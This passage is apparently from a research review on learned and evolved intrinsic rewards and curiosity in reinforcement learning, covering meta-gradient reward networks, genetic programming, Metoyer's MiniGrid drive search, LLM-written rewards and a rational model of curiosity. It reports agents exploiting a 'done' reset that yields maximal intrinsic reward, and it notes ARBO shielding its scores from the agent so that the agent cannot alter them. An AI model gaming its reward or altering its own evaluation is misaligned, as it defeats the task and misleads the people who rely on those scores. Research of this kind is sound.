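In Non-stationary ABC, one of the objects A and C gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and these rewards swap every 250 episodes. Object B always gives −0.5. Agents recovered from a swap much sooner with the learned reward than with the other rewards. They began adjusting a few episodes before the swap, when the learned reward turned negative for what the agent was doing, even though it was still choosing the right object. This made the agent's choices more random.

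This helps because a policy-gradient agent that is nearly certain of its choice learns slowly. If an agent chooses only between A and C, and picks A with probability p, the slope of its expected reward is proportional to p(1 − p), as with the two levers in the previous section. This product is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.16 at p = 0.8, so after the swap the less certain agent's policy changes about 16 times as fast. That agent also tries C in one episode out of five instead of one in a hundred. The drawback is that it makes some bad choices in the last episodes before the swap.

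The reward network could prepare for the swap because it always came after the same number of episodes, which the network could in effect count. If swaps came at random times, the network could at best react quickly or keep the agent somewhat uncertain all the time. Lifetimes within each world also had a fixed length. Training a network on lifetimes of 50 episodes doesn't teach it what to do differently in a lifetime of 5. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) addresses this problem for learned update rules by giving the rule the total training length and the fraction already used as inputs.

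### Removing the memory or the lifetime objective

Zheng and colleagues tested which of their changes mattered by training some reward networks that received only the current time step and others that learned to increase the return of the current episode instead of the lifetime return.

The memory was crucial in all four worlds. Without it, the reward network has no record of which rooms the agent has visited or what reward A gave last time. The lifetime objective helped in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, where the agent sometimes has to accept a bad episode to learn something. If the agent visits A and gets −0.6, an outer loop that counts only the current episode adjusts the learned reward to discourage such visits. The lifetime value function can also count the benefit in later episodes, when the agent knows to choose C.

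Empty Rooms was the exception, probably because exploring there can increase even a single episode's return. An agent that searches unvisited rooms may reach the goal before its 100 steps run out.

Later experiments with a different kind of agent showed a similar pattern. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose actions in small repeated tasks, using the record of its earlier attempts and no exploration bonus. On a choice among three levers with unknown payout rates, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is perfect play, the agent scored 0.70 with a 1,024-token memory and about 0 with a 32-token memory. It also scored about 0 when the payout rates changed, on average, after every episode.

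When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to ignore rewards from later episodes, it did about as well on the levers, but its score in a grid world fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They suspect, but haven't established, that on the levers the model's uncertainty makes its estimates vary enough to produce exploration by accident. Their results for memory and repetition are harder to interpret because they measure exploration mainly by the reward the agent collects. An agent with no memory, or one whose task keeps changing, can't use what it discovers, so we can't tell from a low score whether it explored.

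Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied a similar lifetime objective to language models that act over several turns. They gave a model three attempts at each task and let rewards from later attempts count towards the training of earlier ones. On Minesweeper, the model succeeded on its first attempt 44% of the time, compared with 52% for the best conventionally trained model, but it succeeded within three attempts 74% of the time, compared with 55%. The objective may not be the only cause of this difference, because they also trained the model to write notes on its failures and use them in the next attempt. Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. A discount factor of 0.6 per attempt worked best on two of the tasks, and 0.9 worked best on Minesweeper.

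Both of these studies store knowledge about exploring in the policy, whereas Zheng and colleagues store it in a reward that a new policy must be trained on each time. The knowledge therefore takes longer to affect behavior, but it may be easier to reuse. A later section discusses whether it is.

### When curiosity emerges

Zheng and colleagues conclude that curiosity can emerge by itself when it is useful for the tasks an agent might face. Their evidence is stronger in one respect than that from the worm experiment of Singh and colleagues, because nobody wrote a novelty term into the reward. The network took a raw history as input, was trained to increase extrinsic reward, and learned to reward visits to new places.

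The experimental setup favored this result, however. Zheng and colleagues describe their environments as carefully designed and their experiments as a proof of concept. In each environment, a particular kind of exploration was close to the best possible strategy, and the network trained in that same environment for hundreds of thousands of updates. In Empty Rooms, the layout and starting point also stayed the same. The network may have learned a general rule, such as rewarding visits to new places, or it may have learned a good search route through these four rooms. Maps of the rewards in those rooms can't distinguish the two, and Zheng and colleagues report no test in a different layout.

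An outer loop can also fail to find curiosity even when curiosity would be useful. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how training for total reward over many episodes can get stuck. Exploring increases total reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it finds, and early in training it doesn't. Suppose that learners who found the prize among the ten boxes went back to it on only a fifth of their later pulls and otherwise took the known option. Opening one box would then give an expected total of 7.93 over 20 pulls, less than the 8 for never opening any. The outer loop would discourage opening boxes, so the learners would never get the practice they need to make it worthwhile.

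Norman and Clune demonstrated this on a set of levers where the first always gave a decent reward, but not the highest. RL², a recurrent policy trained on total reward, collected 56, while Thompson sampling, a standard hand-designed method, collected 123. When they trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, then combined them, the combination collected 128. They tested learned policies, not learned rewards, but the outer loop of Zheng and colleagues maximizes the same kind of total, so it could presumably get stuck in the same way. It evidently didn't in Random ABC, where trying A sacrifices little reward and the benefit comes quickly.

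Larger environments would make the outer loop's job harder and require more computing power. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the small amount of research on long lifetimes largely to the computing power it takes, which is beyond many academic groups. Five of the eight researchers behind the 2020 paper have since worked on *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), in which an outer loop discovers the learning algorithm itself rather than just the reward.

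## Evolving drives and reward code

Evolution needs only a score for each candidate reward and a way to make altered copies, so a candidate can be a list of weights, a formula or Python code. Differentiating through an agent's learning, by contrast, works only if small changes to the reward affect that learning smoothly.

### Breeding formulas

Singh and colleagues (2009) found their rewards for the food-and-water grid by trying every entry in a coarse table. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the table with genetic programming, an evolutionary search over short programs. The search creates each new generation by changing part of one surviving program or combining parts of two.

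Niekum used PushGP, a system whose programs are lists of instructions that operate on a stack of numbers. An invented example is "thirst, 0.05, multiply, negate". It puts the agent's thirst (1 or 0) on the stack, puts 0.05 on top, replaces the two numbers with their product and flips the sign. The agent then receives a reward of −0.05 whenever it is thirsty. Changing 0.05 to 0.04 would make the penalty milder, and changing "thirst" to "hunger" would penalize hunger instead.

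Niekum tested the programs in the same grid. Food and water were in a random pair of corners for each agent, and after drinking, the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Programs that read only hunger and thirst beat the best of the 3,240 rewards that Singh and colleagues had tried. A function of two yes-or-no inputs has at most four values, one for each number in the old table, so these programs could improve on the table only by setting its numbers more finely.

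Niekum then gave the programs the agent's position as well. This made the search space much larger, and the best program lagged behind the best two-input program until about the tenth generation, but it ended up slightly ahead. When Niekum added two or four random integers as further inputs, evolution learned to ignore them and slowed relatively little.

Niekum's two-page paper doesn't print the evolved programs or explain what they rewarded, but the programs' inputs limit what they could have rewarded. A program whose only inputs are hunger, thirst and position has no record of where the agent has been, so it can't reward novelty. At most, it could encourage a search by giving higher rewards for certain cells, such as the corners.

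In a longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) think reward search might be particularly useful when the agent may face any of a range of environments, when the environment may change during the agent's lifetime, or when that lifetime is short. In each case, many lifetimes together can reveal something that a single agent has too little time to learn. W. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the reported gain seems slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or the agents are short-lived.

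### Evolving weights while the agents train

Niekum's method trains new agents for every program. Population-based training reduces this effort by letting agents inherit what others have learned. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes many agents training in parallel, each with its own settings. When an agent is ready for comparison, the method compares it with another chosen at random. The worse agent copies the better one's network weights and settings, and the method then adds noise to the copied settings.

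These settings can include the weights of a reward function. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues used the method this way to train agents to play Capture the Flag in a 3D first-person video game. Evolution adjusted how much internal reward each agent received for each event on a predefined list. This extended evolved rewards to large neural networks and a visually complex game, but evolution could only reweight the listed events.

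Inheritance also changes what the outer loop measures, because reward weights survive if they suit partly trained agents and may be of little use to an agent starting from scratch. According to Bai and colleagues, population-based training favours whatever currently performs best and may lose "late bloomers". An exploration bonus can easily be a late bloomer, which is also why short meta-gradient windows undervalue it. A later variant, FIRE PBT, compares how fast agents are improving and keeps separate subpopulations to preserve diversity.

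An evolutionary search also needs some candidates to score better than others, because it can't select among them if they all score zero. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a navigation project by Chiang and colleagues that scored rewards by a sparse objective, such as whether an agent reached its goal. The scores were still informative because the agents got a variety of tasks, many of them easy, such as reaching nearby goals in uncluttered environments.

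### Four drives and twelve numbers

Metoyer, whose preprint appeared in 2026, returned to small worlds and newly initialised agents. The agents live in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward has four drives, one for each of these events: seeing a view that is new in the current episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, and toggling a door or box. (Closing a door counts as toggling it.)

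Each drive has a need h between 0 and 1, which starts every episode at 0.5. At each step, the need grows by its refill rate g and, if the event has occurred, falls by its relief s:

new h = h + g − s · (1 if the event occurred, otherwise 0),

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. The four needs together make up the total drive,

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

and the intrinsic reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it. The agent thus earns a reward when an event reduces a need with a positive weight. With a negative weight, the same event brings a penalty. This form goes back to models of homeostasis, in which food is rewarding because it relieves a bodily need. PPO learns from the sum of this reward and the task's reward.

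Each of four drives had a weight, a relief and a refill rate, and Metoyer searched for these twelve numbers in two ways. The first, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the twelve numbers, tests them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those that did best. It tested 12 generations of 10 candidates. The second, random search, drew 120 candidates in advance, so their scores did not affect which candidates it tested.

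Each candidate trained six agents, three on each of two tasks, for about two million steps per agent. Its score was the agents' average success rate over the course of training (the area under the learning curve), so a candidate scored high only if its agents learned early and stayed successful. Metoyer then retrained the three best candidates from each method with ten new random seeds per task and chose one winner per method. This brought the total to 1,560 training runs, for which the cloud provider billed about $22. Before the search began, Metoyer had published the protocol, including the tests that would count as evidence.

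In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The final evaluation used 20 new seeds for each reward and task:

| Reward added to the task's reward | DoorKey: mean area | DoorKey: agents that solved it | UnlockPickup: mean area | UnlockPickup: agents that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 8 of 20 | 0.003 | 0 of 20 |
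| Novelty bonus, reset each episode | 0.603 | 17 of 20 | 0.006 | 0 of 20 |
| Earlier hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 20 of 20 | 0.073 | 1 of 20 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 20 of 20 | 0.349 | 8 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 20 of 20 | 0.294 | 3 of 20 |

Both winners clearly helped on the tasks used to select them. The improvement was largest in UnlockPickup, where agents without the searched rewards learned almost nothing, though most agents still didn't solve the task. In DoorKey, the hand-designed reward from an earlier paper by Metoyer had the highest mean area, so finding a good reward for that task didn't require a search.

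Metoyer predicted that the CMA-ES winner would beat the random-search winner on both tasks, but neither test supported this. In DoorKey, the random-search winner had the higher average. In UnlockPickup, the CMA-ES winner was ahead by 0.055, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.19 before correcting for multiple tests). These results don't show that the two rewards are equally good, and comparing one winner from each method can't show which method is generally better.

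During the search itself, CMA-ES had appeared clearly ahead. Its three finalists scored 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676, compared with 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510 for those from random search. On new seeds, the CMA-ES finalists fell to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497, while the random-search finalists rose to 0.632, 0.626 and 0.619.

One would expect a fall after choosing the highest of 120 noisy scores. But Metoyer chose the random-search finalists the same way, and their scores rose. Metoyer suggests that the seeds may have mattered. All ten candidates in a generation or batch used the same seeds, so an easy set could have raised all their scores.

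In the final evaluation, which provides a third set of scores, the CMA-ES winner averaged 0.593 across the two tasks in the table and the random-search winner averaged 0.581, so their order reversed again. Differences of a few hundredths between finalists are evidently weak evidence of which reward is better.

### What the winning rewards pay for

Because the formula is so simple, we can calculate what each event is worth if it occurs at the start of an episode:

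| First event of its kind | CMA-ES winner | Random-search winner |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | about 0 |
| Toggle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the CMA-ES winner, one pickup, drop or toggle empties the corresponding need, which never refills. The agent therefore gets a reward only for the first event of each kind in an episode, so it can't collect more by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same key.

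Only the need for new views refills, and it takes about 258 steps to go from empty to full. A second new view on the step right after the first brings no reward, because the need is still zero. After 100 steps without anything new, the need has grown to 0.39, and the next new view brings a reward of 0.083. But the agent has already lost 0.083 in reward over those 100 steps, since a rise in V counts as a negative reward. Apart from the first reward and the effects of discounting, this drive acts as a penalty that builds slowly while the agent sees nothing new and that the next new view cancels. A count-based bonus, by contrast, would reward the agent for each of several new places in a row.

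The high reward for dropping may not reflect the needs of UnlockPickup, where an agent can carry only one object and so must put down the key before it can pick up the box. The random-search winner slightly penalises drops, and the tests couldn't distinguish its results from those of the CMA-ES winner. Among all 120 random-search candidates, those with a positive weight on drops had a lower average score (0.105) than those with a negative weight (0.171).

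The two winners' weights are most similar for the first toggle. The agent can't open a locked door without a key, so a reward for opening the door also gives it a reason to fetch the key. This may be why the random-search winner did well with almost no reward for pickups. Random-search candidates with a positive weight on toggling scored 0.204 on average, versus 0.068 for the rest. These are only correlations, and retraining agents with one drive removed at a time would be a better test.

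Metoyer suggests that random search did about as well as CMA-ES because only four yes-or-no choices mattered: positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refill for either. Each has an even chance of being right in a random candidate, so about one candidate in 16, or seven or eight of the 120, would get all four right. If this explanation is correct, the search mainly had to identify which events on Metoyer's list to reward, and to reward them only once.

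### A reset action the search never saw

Metoyer then trained new agents in DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner and changed one detail of the environment. MiniGrid has an action called "done" that normally does nothing in this task. Now it set all four needs to zero. Since the formula rewards a fall in the needs, using this action on the first step pays

0.25 · (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64,

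where the numbers in brackets are the four weights and 0.25 is the square of the starting need.

This is also the maximum intrinsic reward an agent can collect in an episode. Without discounting, the rewards add up to V at the start minus V at the end, and V can't fall below zero if all weights are positive. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. The agent can approach this limit by seeing something new and then picking up, dropping and toggling things, or reach it with a single reset.

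The mean area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Metoyer had registered a prediction of this drop. The agents with the reset also did worse than those trained on the task's reward alone, whose mean area was 0.286, but this comparison used different seeds and wasn't one of the registered tests.

In the last tenth of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour stayed fairly close to random, while agents without the reset became decisive. Even so, the agents with the reset collected an average intrinsic reward of 0.637 per episode, almost the maximum.

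After a reset, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles stay empty for the rest of the episode, so those drives no longer lead the agent to the key or the door. This explains why the reward stopped helping, but not why agents with it did worse than agents with no added reward. Perhaps the need for new views, which does refill, kept resets slightly worthwhile, so the agents continued to waste steps on them, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

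Selection couldn't have prevented the collapse, because "done" had no effect on the needs during the search. Two rewards that differed only in how they responded to a reset would have received the same score. The search also favoured positive weights on useful events, because a candidate needs them to encourage those events. These weights made the winner vulnerable, because the sum of the weights determines the reward for a reset at the start of an episode. By this calculation, the random-search winner would also give a reward of about 0.175 for a first-step reset, but Metoyer didn't test this.

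Metoyer had previously seen agents exploit a reset in the same way under a hand-designed reward, so the search didn't create this weakness, but it didn't remove it either. Metoyer recommends selecting on environments that include foreseeable exploits and on tasks that differ more in structure. This should help against known exploits such as the reset, but not against those that nobody has thought to include.

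### Language models as authors of rewards

Longer programs are hard to evolve in practice because random changes to code often break it. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) point this out for the code of learning algorithms in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. A language model can propose changes that are more likely to run and make sense. It can also read a description of the task, which genetic programming can't use.

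Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) applied this idea to reward functions. A language model writes a batch of candidate rewards as code, an inner loop trains an agent on each, and the model then revises the best one based on the training results. According to Metoyer's review of earlier work, Ma and colleagues reported better results with these rewards than with expert-written ones on most of their tasks.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes how later systems changed the way the search uses earlier candidates. REvolve keeps a population and selects parents by their scores. RF-Agent arranges candidates in a tree and extends the branch that looks most promising after allowing for uncertainty. R* alternates between rewriting the program's structure and adjusting its numbers. In complex control tasks, one evaluation can take hours and a whole search hundreds of hours, so it matters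 how much a system learns from each candidate.

Li and colleagues found that a tree search wasted much of this information. Over seven robot-hand tasks, 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent the full record of scores, training curves and error messages, along with the agent's own notes. The agent chooses what to read before it writes the next batch of rewards. With equal numbers of evaluations, ARBO's rewards raised the success rate on robot-hand tasks by 29.9% over the average of the competing methods.

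ARBO still relies on a hand-written rule for exploration in its outer loop. Li and colleagues were concerned that the agent would keep refining its current best reward, so they use a fixed schedule to make it start afresh at the beginning and again after several rounds without improvement. They also keep the evaluation outside the agent's reach so that it can't alter its own scores, but this can't reveal a failure that never occurs during evaluation, like the one Metoyer found.

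In most of these systems, the language model doesn't change during the search. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it to propose better rewards. The proposer, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, combines four ready-made measurements into a formula, and an inner loop trains a second language model with that formula as its reward. The proposer learns by policy gradient, with the formula as the action and the second model's success rate on validation tasks as the return.

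For tasks in a simulated household, the four measurements are overall success and the average quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3.

If an attempt succeeds (g₁ = 1) and its three thirds score 0.5, 1 and 0, its reward is 1.25. On the standard household test, models trained on the formula the proposer found succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a plain average of the four measurements and 76.6% for success alone.

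In mathematics, the choice of how to combine the four measurements mattered more. They included the correctness of the answer and crude checks, such as whether the solution contained step markers. Averaging them reduced accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, while the discovered formula raised it to 60.5%. Cheng and colleagues also report that, with the same compute, the trained proposer beat both random search and an untrained proposer. Random search was more competitive in Metoyer's experiment, perhaps because a few simple choices were enough.

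A better reward can't help much if the agent's observations are hard to learn from. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) therefore uses a language model to evolve the observation code and the reward code together. The system, LIMEN, sorts its archive by the number of observed features and the complexity of the reward code, so that it keeps both simple and complicated candidates. Each run produces 30 candidates and trains agents with three seeds on those that pass the initial checks.

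In a grid world where the agent had to place one object next to another, evolving only the reward led to a success rate of 19%, compared with 99% for evolving both the reward and the observations. In a harder task with several rooms, the rates were 1% and 85%. For a robot arm that had to follow a moving target, evolving only the observations failed completely. Jaswal and colleagues, like Metoyer, didn't trust the scores used to select the winners, so these figures come from ten new seeds per reward.

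Each of these language-model systems searched for a reward for a particular task or benchmark, rather than a general exploration bonus. Li and colleagues state their goal as the optimal reward problem for a single task. They score the best policy an agent reaches during training, whereas a lifetime return would also count what the agent earned along the way.

The form of the rewards is another obstacle. Li and colleagues define a reward as a function of the current state and action. That rules out bonuses based on visit counts or on the errors of a model the agent trains, unless the state itself records past visits. LIMEN's rewards can also depend on the next state and on statistics such as progress through the episode, but the system as described gives them no memory across episodes.

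There is also less reason to look for such a bonus when the language model is given the task. It can find the goal in the environment's code and reward the agent for getting closer, whereas curiosity is most useful when nobody knows in advance what will lead to success.

*RLDiscover*, mentioned with the program searches, came closer because its language model could rewrite exploration bonuses, among other parts. However, these bonuses weren't what recurred in its winning programs.

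Sygkounas and colleagues also searched for something general, adapting REvolve to evolve whole learning rules and scoring each rule by its average performance in five environments, two of which have rare rewards. Each candidate needed 25 training runs, and a generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, even though the environments were standard benchmarks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. A similar search for exploration bonuses might need comparable computation.

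## Which drives were rediscovered, and what that means

Several of these outer loops selected a reward that resembles a known one, such as a bonus for actions the agent hasn't taken lately, a variant of random network distillation (RND), or a reward for visiting new places. An outer loop rediscovers a drive when it selects one that people had already designed or observed in animals. A rediscovery is better evidence that the drive is useful if the search could easily have selected a different one, and this varies a lot between searches.

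### Three grades of rediscovery

In the weakest form of rediscovery, researchers write a formula with a few terms, at least one of which is a known drive, and the search sets the weights. It can remove the drive with a weight of zero or reverse it with a negative one, but it can't produce a drive that isn't in the formula.

In assembly, which ranks higher, the search combines the parts it is given, such as networks, distances and losses, into a known exploration bonus or a close variant. None of these parts is an exploration bonus by itself.

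The highest grade is emergence, in which the drive appears as training adjusts the weights of the reward function. That function is a general function approximator, such as a recurrent network, with no built-in term for novelty or surprise.

| Search | Grade | Selection score | Drive found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, boxes | Menu | Food eaten | Opening boxes |
| Singh and colleagues, hidden worms | Menu | Worms eaten | Actions not taken lately |
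| Sorg, dark room | Menu | Worms eaten | Actions seldom tried, and avoiding places the model predicts badly |
| Metoyer | Menu | Success rate during training | New views, pickups and toggles |
| Alet and colleagues, preliminary search | Assembly | Performance in the grid world | RND with several predictors |
| Alet and colleagues, main search | Assembly | Distinct cells visited | FAST and the cycle-consistency program |
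| Zheng and colleagues | Emergence | Lifetime return | Unvisited places, objects worth trying, and a key |

The reward in the boxes world was a plain table of values, but Singh and colleagues still limited which drives could be found by choosing the table's inputs. They included the status of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them. The drive they found resembles the one in Harlow's puzzle-solving monkeys.

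Niekum's evolved formulas and LIRPG, the meta-gradient method that looks one policy update ahead, are missing because nobody reported which events they rewarded. Rewards written by language models are hard to count as rediscoveries, because the models were presumably trained on the papers on curiosity and could be reproducing a known bonus.

### Did the researchers put the answer in?

One can object that in most of these cases the researchers built the answer into the search space or the score. A narrow search space limits which kinds of exploration the search can find, while a score that counts exploration ensures that it finds some kind.

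The worm experiment searched a narrow space in which only the recency term could encourage exploration, but its score did not favour exploration for its own sake. Half of the weight pairs in the search reward novelty, so chance alone would produce a positive sign about half the time. The result counts as evidence because the effect was large. Agents with the best reward ate almost seven times as many worms as agents acting at random.

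The same reasoning weakens the evidence for a novelty drive in Metoyer's results. Both winning rewards give new views a positive weight, but if the sign of that weight made no difference, both would be positive one time in four. Metoyer tentatively attributes the success of random search to four choices, none of which concerns new views. Metoyer interprets the selected drives as a fit to the two training tasks, which both involve a key and a door, and this makes them useful for those tasks but hardly a rediscovery of curiosity.

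The options a search rejects from its menu can also be informative. In Sorg's dark room, the search could have selected something like a prediction-error bonus, but it selected a large penalty for unpredictable places. Outer loops have therefore selected both bonuses and penalties for unfamiliarity, depending on whether the agent could learn from it.

Alet and colleagues searched a much wider space, but their score measured only exploration, so some way of exploring was certain to win. Their search for a reward combiner came closer to testing whether exploring was worthwhile, because they scored the combiners on lunar lander's own reward. That search could have rejected curiosity, since their language could express combiners that ignore the bonus, such as one that only rescales the task reward. The winner kept the bonus and gave it the most weight early in the agent's life, which is modest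 evidence from one environment that curiosity helped.

The recurrent reward network of Zheng and colleagues avoids both problems, although the researchers still chose worlds in which exploring helped. The result shows that an outer loop can find curiosity without a hint in the formula, but not how often it would do so in worlds that weren't chosen because exploring helps there.

### What kind of bonus is FAST?

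The preliminary search by Alet and colleagues is the clearest case of assembly. The winning program, the RND variant with several predictors, is a prediction-error bonus that acts as a novelty bonus, like RND.

Alet and colleagues drew on published bonuses when they designed the language, which made it easier for the search to find a variant of RND. An ensemble of five networks is a single operation in the language, so to get from RND to the preliminary winner, the search mainly had to replace one network with an ensemble. None of the 16 best programs in the later, larger search was a variant of RND, although the language could still express RND. The first search alone would have seemed to confirm a bonus people had already invented.

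FAST is harder to classify. It rewards the distance between a network's action predictions in two successive states. It isn't a prediction-error bonus, because its formula doesn't include the action the agent took. Suppose the network predicts "forward" in one cell and "left" in the next, and is right both times. Its error is close to zero, but FAST still gives a bonus. If the network makes the same wrong prediction in both cells, the error is large and the bonus is zero.

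FAST also doesn't meet the definition of a novelty bonus. The agent gets no bonus for entering a new cell if the network's output there matches its output for the previous cell, yet it can get a large one for a step it has taken a thousand times. In the 2024 reimplementation, the bonus rose during training. FAST rewards moving between places where the agent tends to act differently. In short lifetimes in an empty room, this happened to make the agent cover a lot of ground, so FAST scored well on exploration and the search selected it.

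FAST does resemble one hand-designed bonus, impact-driven exploration, which other researchers published in the same year and which Metoyer lists among the known methods. Both reward the distance between learned descriptions of successive states, but impact-driven exploration divides that distance by a count of visits within the episode, so repeating a step earns less each time. The resemblance makes FAST less unusual than it first appeared. But because two groups reached similar ideas at about the same time, this is a parallel discovery rather than a rediscovery in the usual sense.

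Alet and colleagues trace the cycle-consistency program's untrained network to RND, and its prediction of another state's features to work by Pathak and colleagues. The part of the program's bonus that comes from prediction errors is a rediscovery, while the part that comes from the distance between random codes again resembles impact-driven exploration.

The language leaves out drives such as count-based bonuses, learning progress and goal generation, so the search could not have found them, and their absence from the results is not evidence about their merit. The language does have buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups, so it can express bonuses that compare a state with a stored list of earlier ones, including something close to novelty search, an older method of this type. No such program reached the top 16, but this is only weak evidence against combining these bonuses with PPO in that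 room, because half of the programs never ran.

### Empowerment and learning progress

None of the outer loops described here selected learning progress or empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over what it will perceive. Most of them couldn't have, because neither was among the options in the searches by Singh and colleagues, Sorg, and Metoyer.

The language of Alet and colleagues has queues, averages and subtraction, so it may allow a crude imitation of learning progress in which the bonus is the average of recent prediction errors minus the current one. But the recent errors would come from other states, so the bonus would reward the agent for moving from a state it predicts poorly to one it predicts well, even if it learned nothing.

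Sorg's dark-room reward is the closest to a reward for learning progress. An agent with this reward goes to unfamiliar places and leaves those it can't learn to predict, which is roughly what rewarding learning progress is meant to achieve.

The learned reward in Zheng and colleagues' work may partly reflect empowerment. It rewarded agents for fetching a key, and an empowerment bonus would do the same because holding a key increases what an agent can do next. However, agents also needed the key to open the boxes and get the extrinsic reward, which is enough to explain the result. A test with a key that opens only empty boxes would distinguish the two explanations, because an empowerment bonus would still reward fetching it, while a reward trained on extrinsic success should not.

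### When novelty is the better thing to seek

Psychologists have two main accounts of what makes people curious. In one, people are most curious about whatever is newest, and in the other, about things that are neither familiar nor baffling. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths argue that each account is right in a different kind of environment. They work out what an ideal learner should investigate and treat curiosity as the mechanism by which people approximate it.

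Their learner faces a set of items and earns a reward later if it meets an item again and responds correctly. For each item, let h be the number of times the learner has met it, κ how easy it is to learn, and p the probability that it will come up later. The learner's confidence that it knows the right response is

c = 1 − e^(−κh),

which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The value of everything the learner knows is the sum of p · c over all items. One more look at an item raises that sum at the rate

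p · κ · e^(−κh).

Dubey and Griffiths identify curiosity with this quantity. Since e^(−κh) equals 1 − c, the quantity is the probability of needing the item, multiplied by the ease of learning it and by how much the learner still doesn't know.

Everything then depends on how p relates to h. If past encounters don't predict future ones, p is the same for all items and the newest item is the best choice. If familiar items are the ones that tend to return, p grows with h. A brand-new item is then unlikely to matter, a very familiar one has little left to teach, and the best choice lies in between. For items with κ = 0.5, the relative values are as follows (only comparisons within a column mean anything):

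| Times met | Confidence | Value if all items are equally likely to return | Value if familiar items return more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.009 | 0.073 |

In their example, someone living in San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega until they get a new job there.

When familiar items return more often, curiosity in this model always peaks at 63% confidence. Dubey and Griffiths call the formula from Loewenstein's information-gap theory very similar. It also rises and then falls, but it peaks at 37% confidence.

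The formula also covers differences in difficulty. If all items are equally likely to return and the learner has met each of them h times, the best one to study has κ = 1/h. After two encounters the best item has κ = 0.5, and after ten it is a harder one with κ = 0.1, so the ideal learner moves from easy to hard material. A television showing static has κ = 0, so studying it has no value, however new each picture is. Without p, the formula is the rate at which confidence improves, which is a form of learning progress. Dubey and Griffiths object that the usual learning-progress theory ignores p, and so treats useless knowledge like useful knowledge.

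They tested the model on people recruited online. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence on 40 trivia questions and could then reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards they could earn money on ten of the questions. One group learned that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to come up, and mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of. The other group learned that all questions were equally likely, and revealed more answers the less confident they were.

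In the second experiment, participants had 30 guesses to practise three games that required key sequences of one, three and six presses. They spent about 14 guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hard one. When the hard game had an 80% chance of coming up in the paid round, participants spent about 16 guesses on it. They also spent more guesses on it when they had more practice beforehand.

These results fit the model well, but people who wanted the money and felt no curiosity would have behaved in much the same way. Dubey and Griffiths avoid the problem by counting all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever its motive. Participants also rated their curiosity before they heard how the paid questions would be chosen, and these ratings are closer to what "curiosity" usually means. In both groups the ratings were highest at moderate confidence, though the relationship was weak (r = 0.2).

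### Comparing the model with the searches

Zheng and colleagues mention this analysis as a parallel to their hypothesis that information-seeking emerges when it is useful. Their results in two worlds with uncertain rewards are consistent with it. In Empty Rooms, one visit shows whether a place contains the goal, so only unvisited places are worth exploring, and only until the agent finds the goal. The learned reward followed this pattern.

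The penalty for object B in Random ABC also fits if p is the chance that knowing something will change what the agent does, because that chance is zero for B.

The model assumes that confidence only grows with exposure, so it has to change to account for the hidden worms. A corridor that was empty a while ago may contain a worm now, so the agent's knowledge goes out of date. If confidence also decays with time, checking a corridor becomes more valuable the longer the agent has stayed away, which matches the selected recency bonus. The boxes are a poorer test, because the reward for opening them had no memory. It couldn't be reduced once the agent had learned how to open a box, even if this would have been better.

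The results of Alet and colleagues can't confirm the model. Their score gives every cell the same value on the first visit and none afterwards, so novelty is by definition the right thing to seek.

None of the searches selected a drive that peaks at intermediate familiarity, but this isn't evidence against Dubey and Griffiths. A search would select such a drive only if the reward had memory and the environment had items that take several encounters to learn and recur more often the more familiar they are. No study here combined these conditions.

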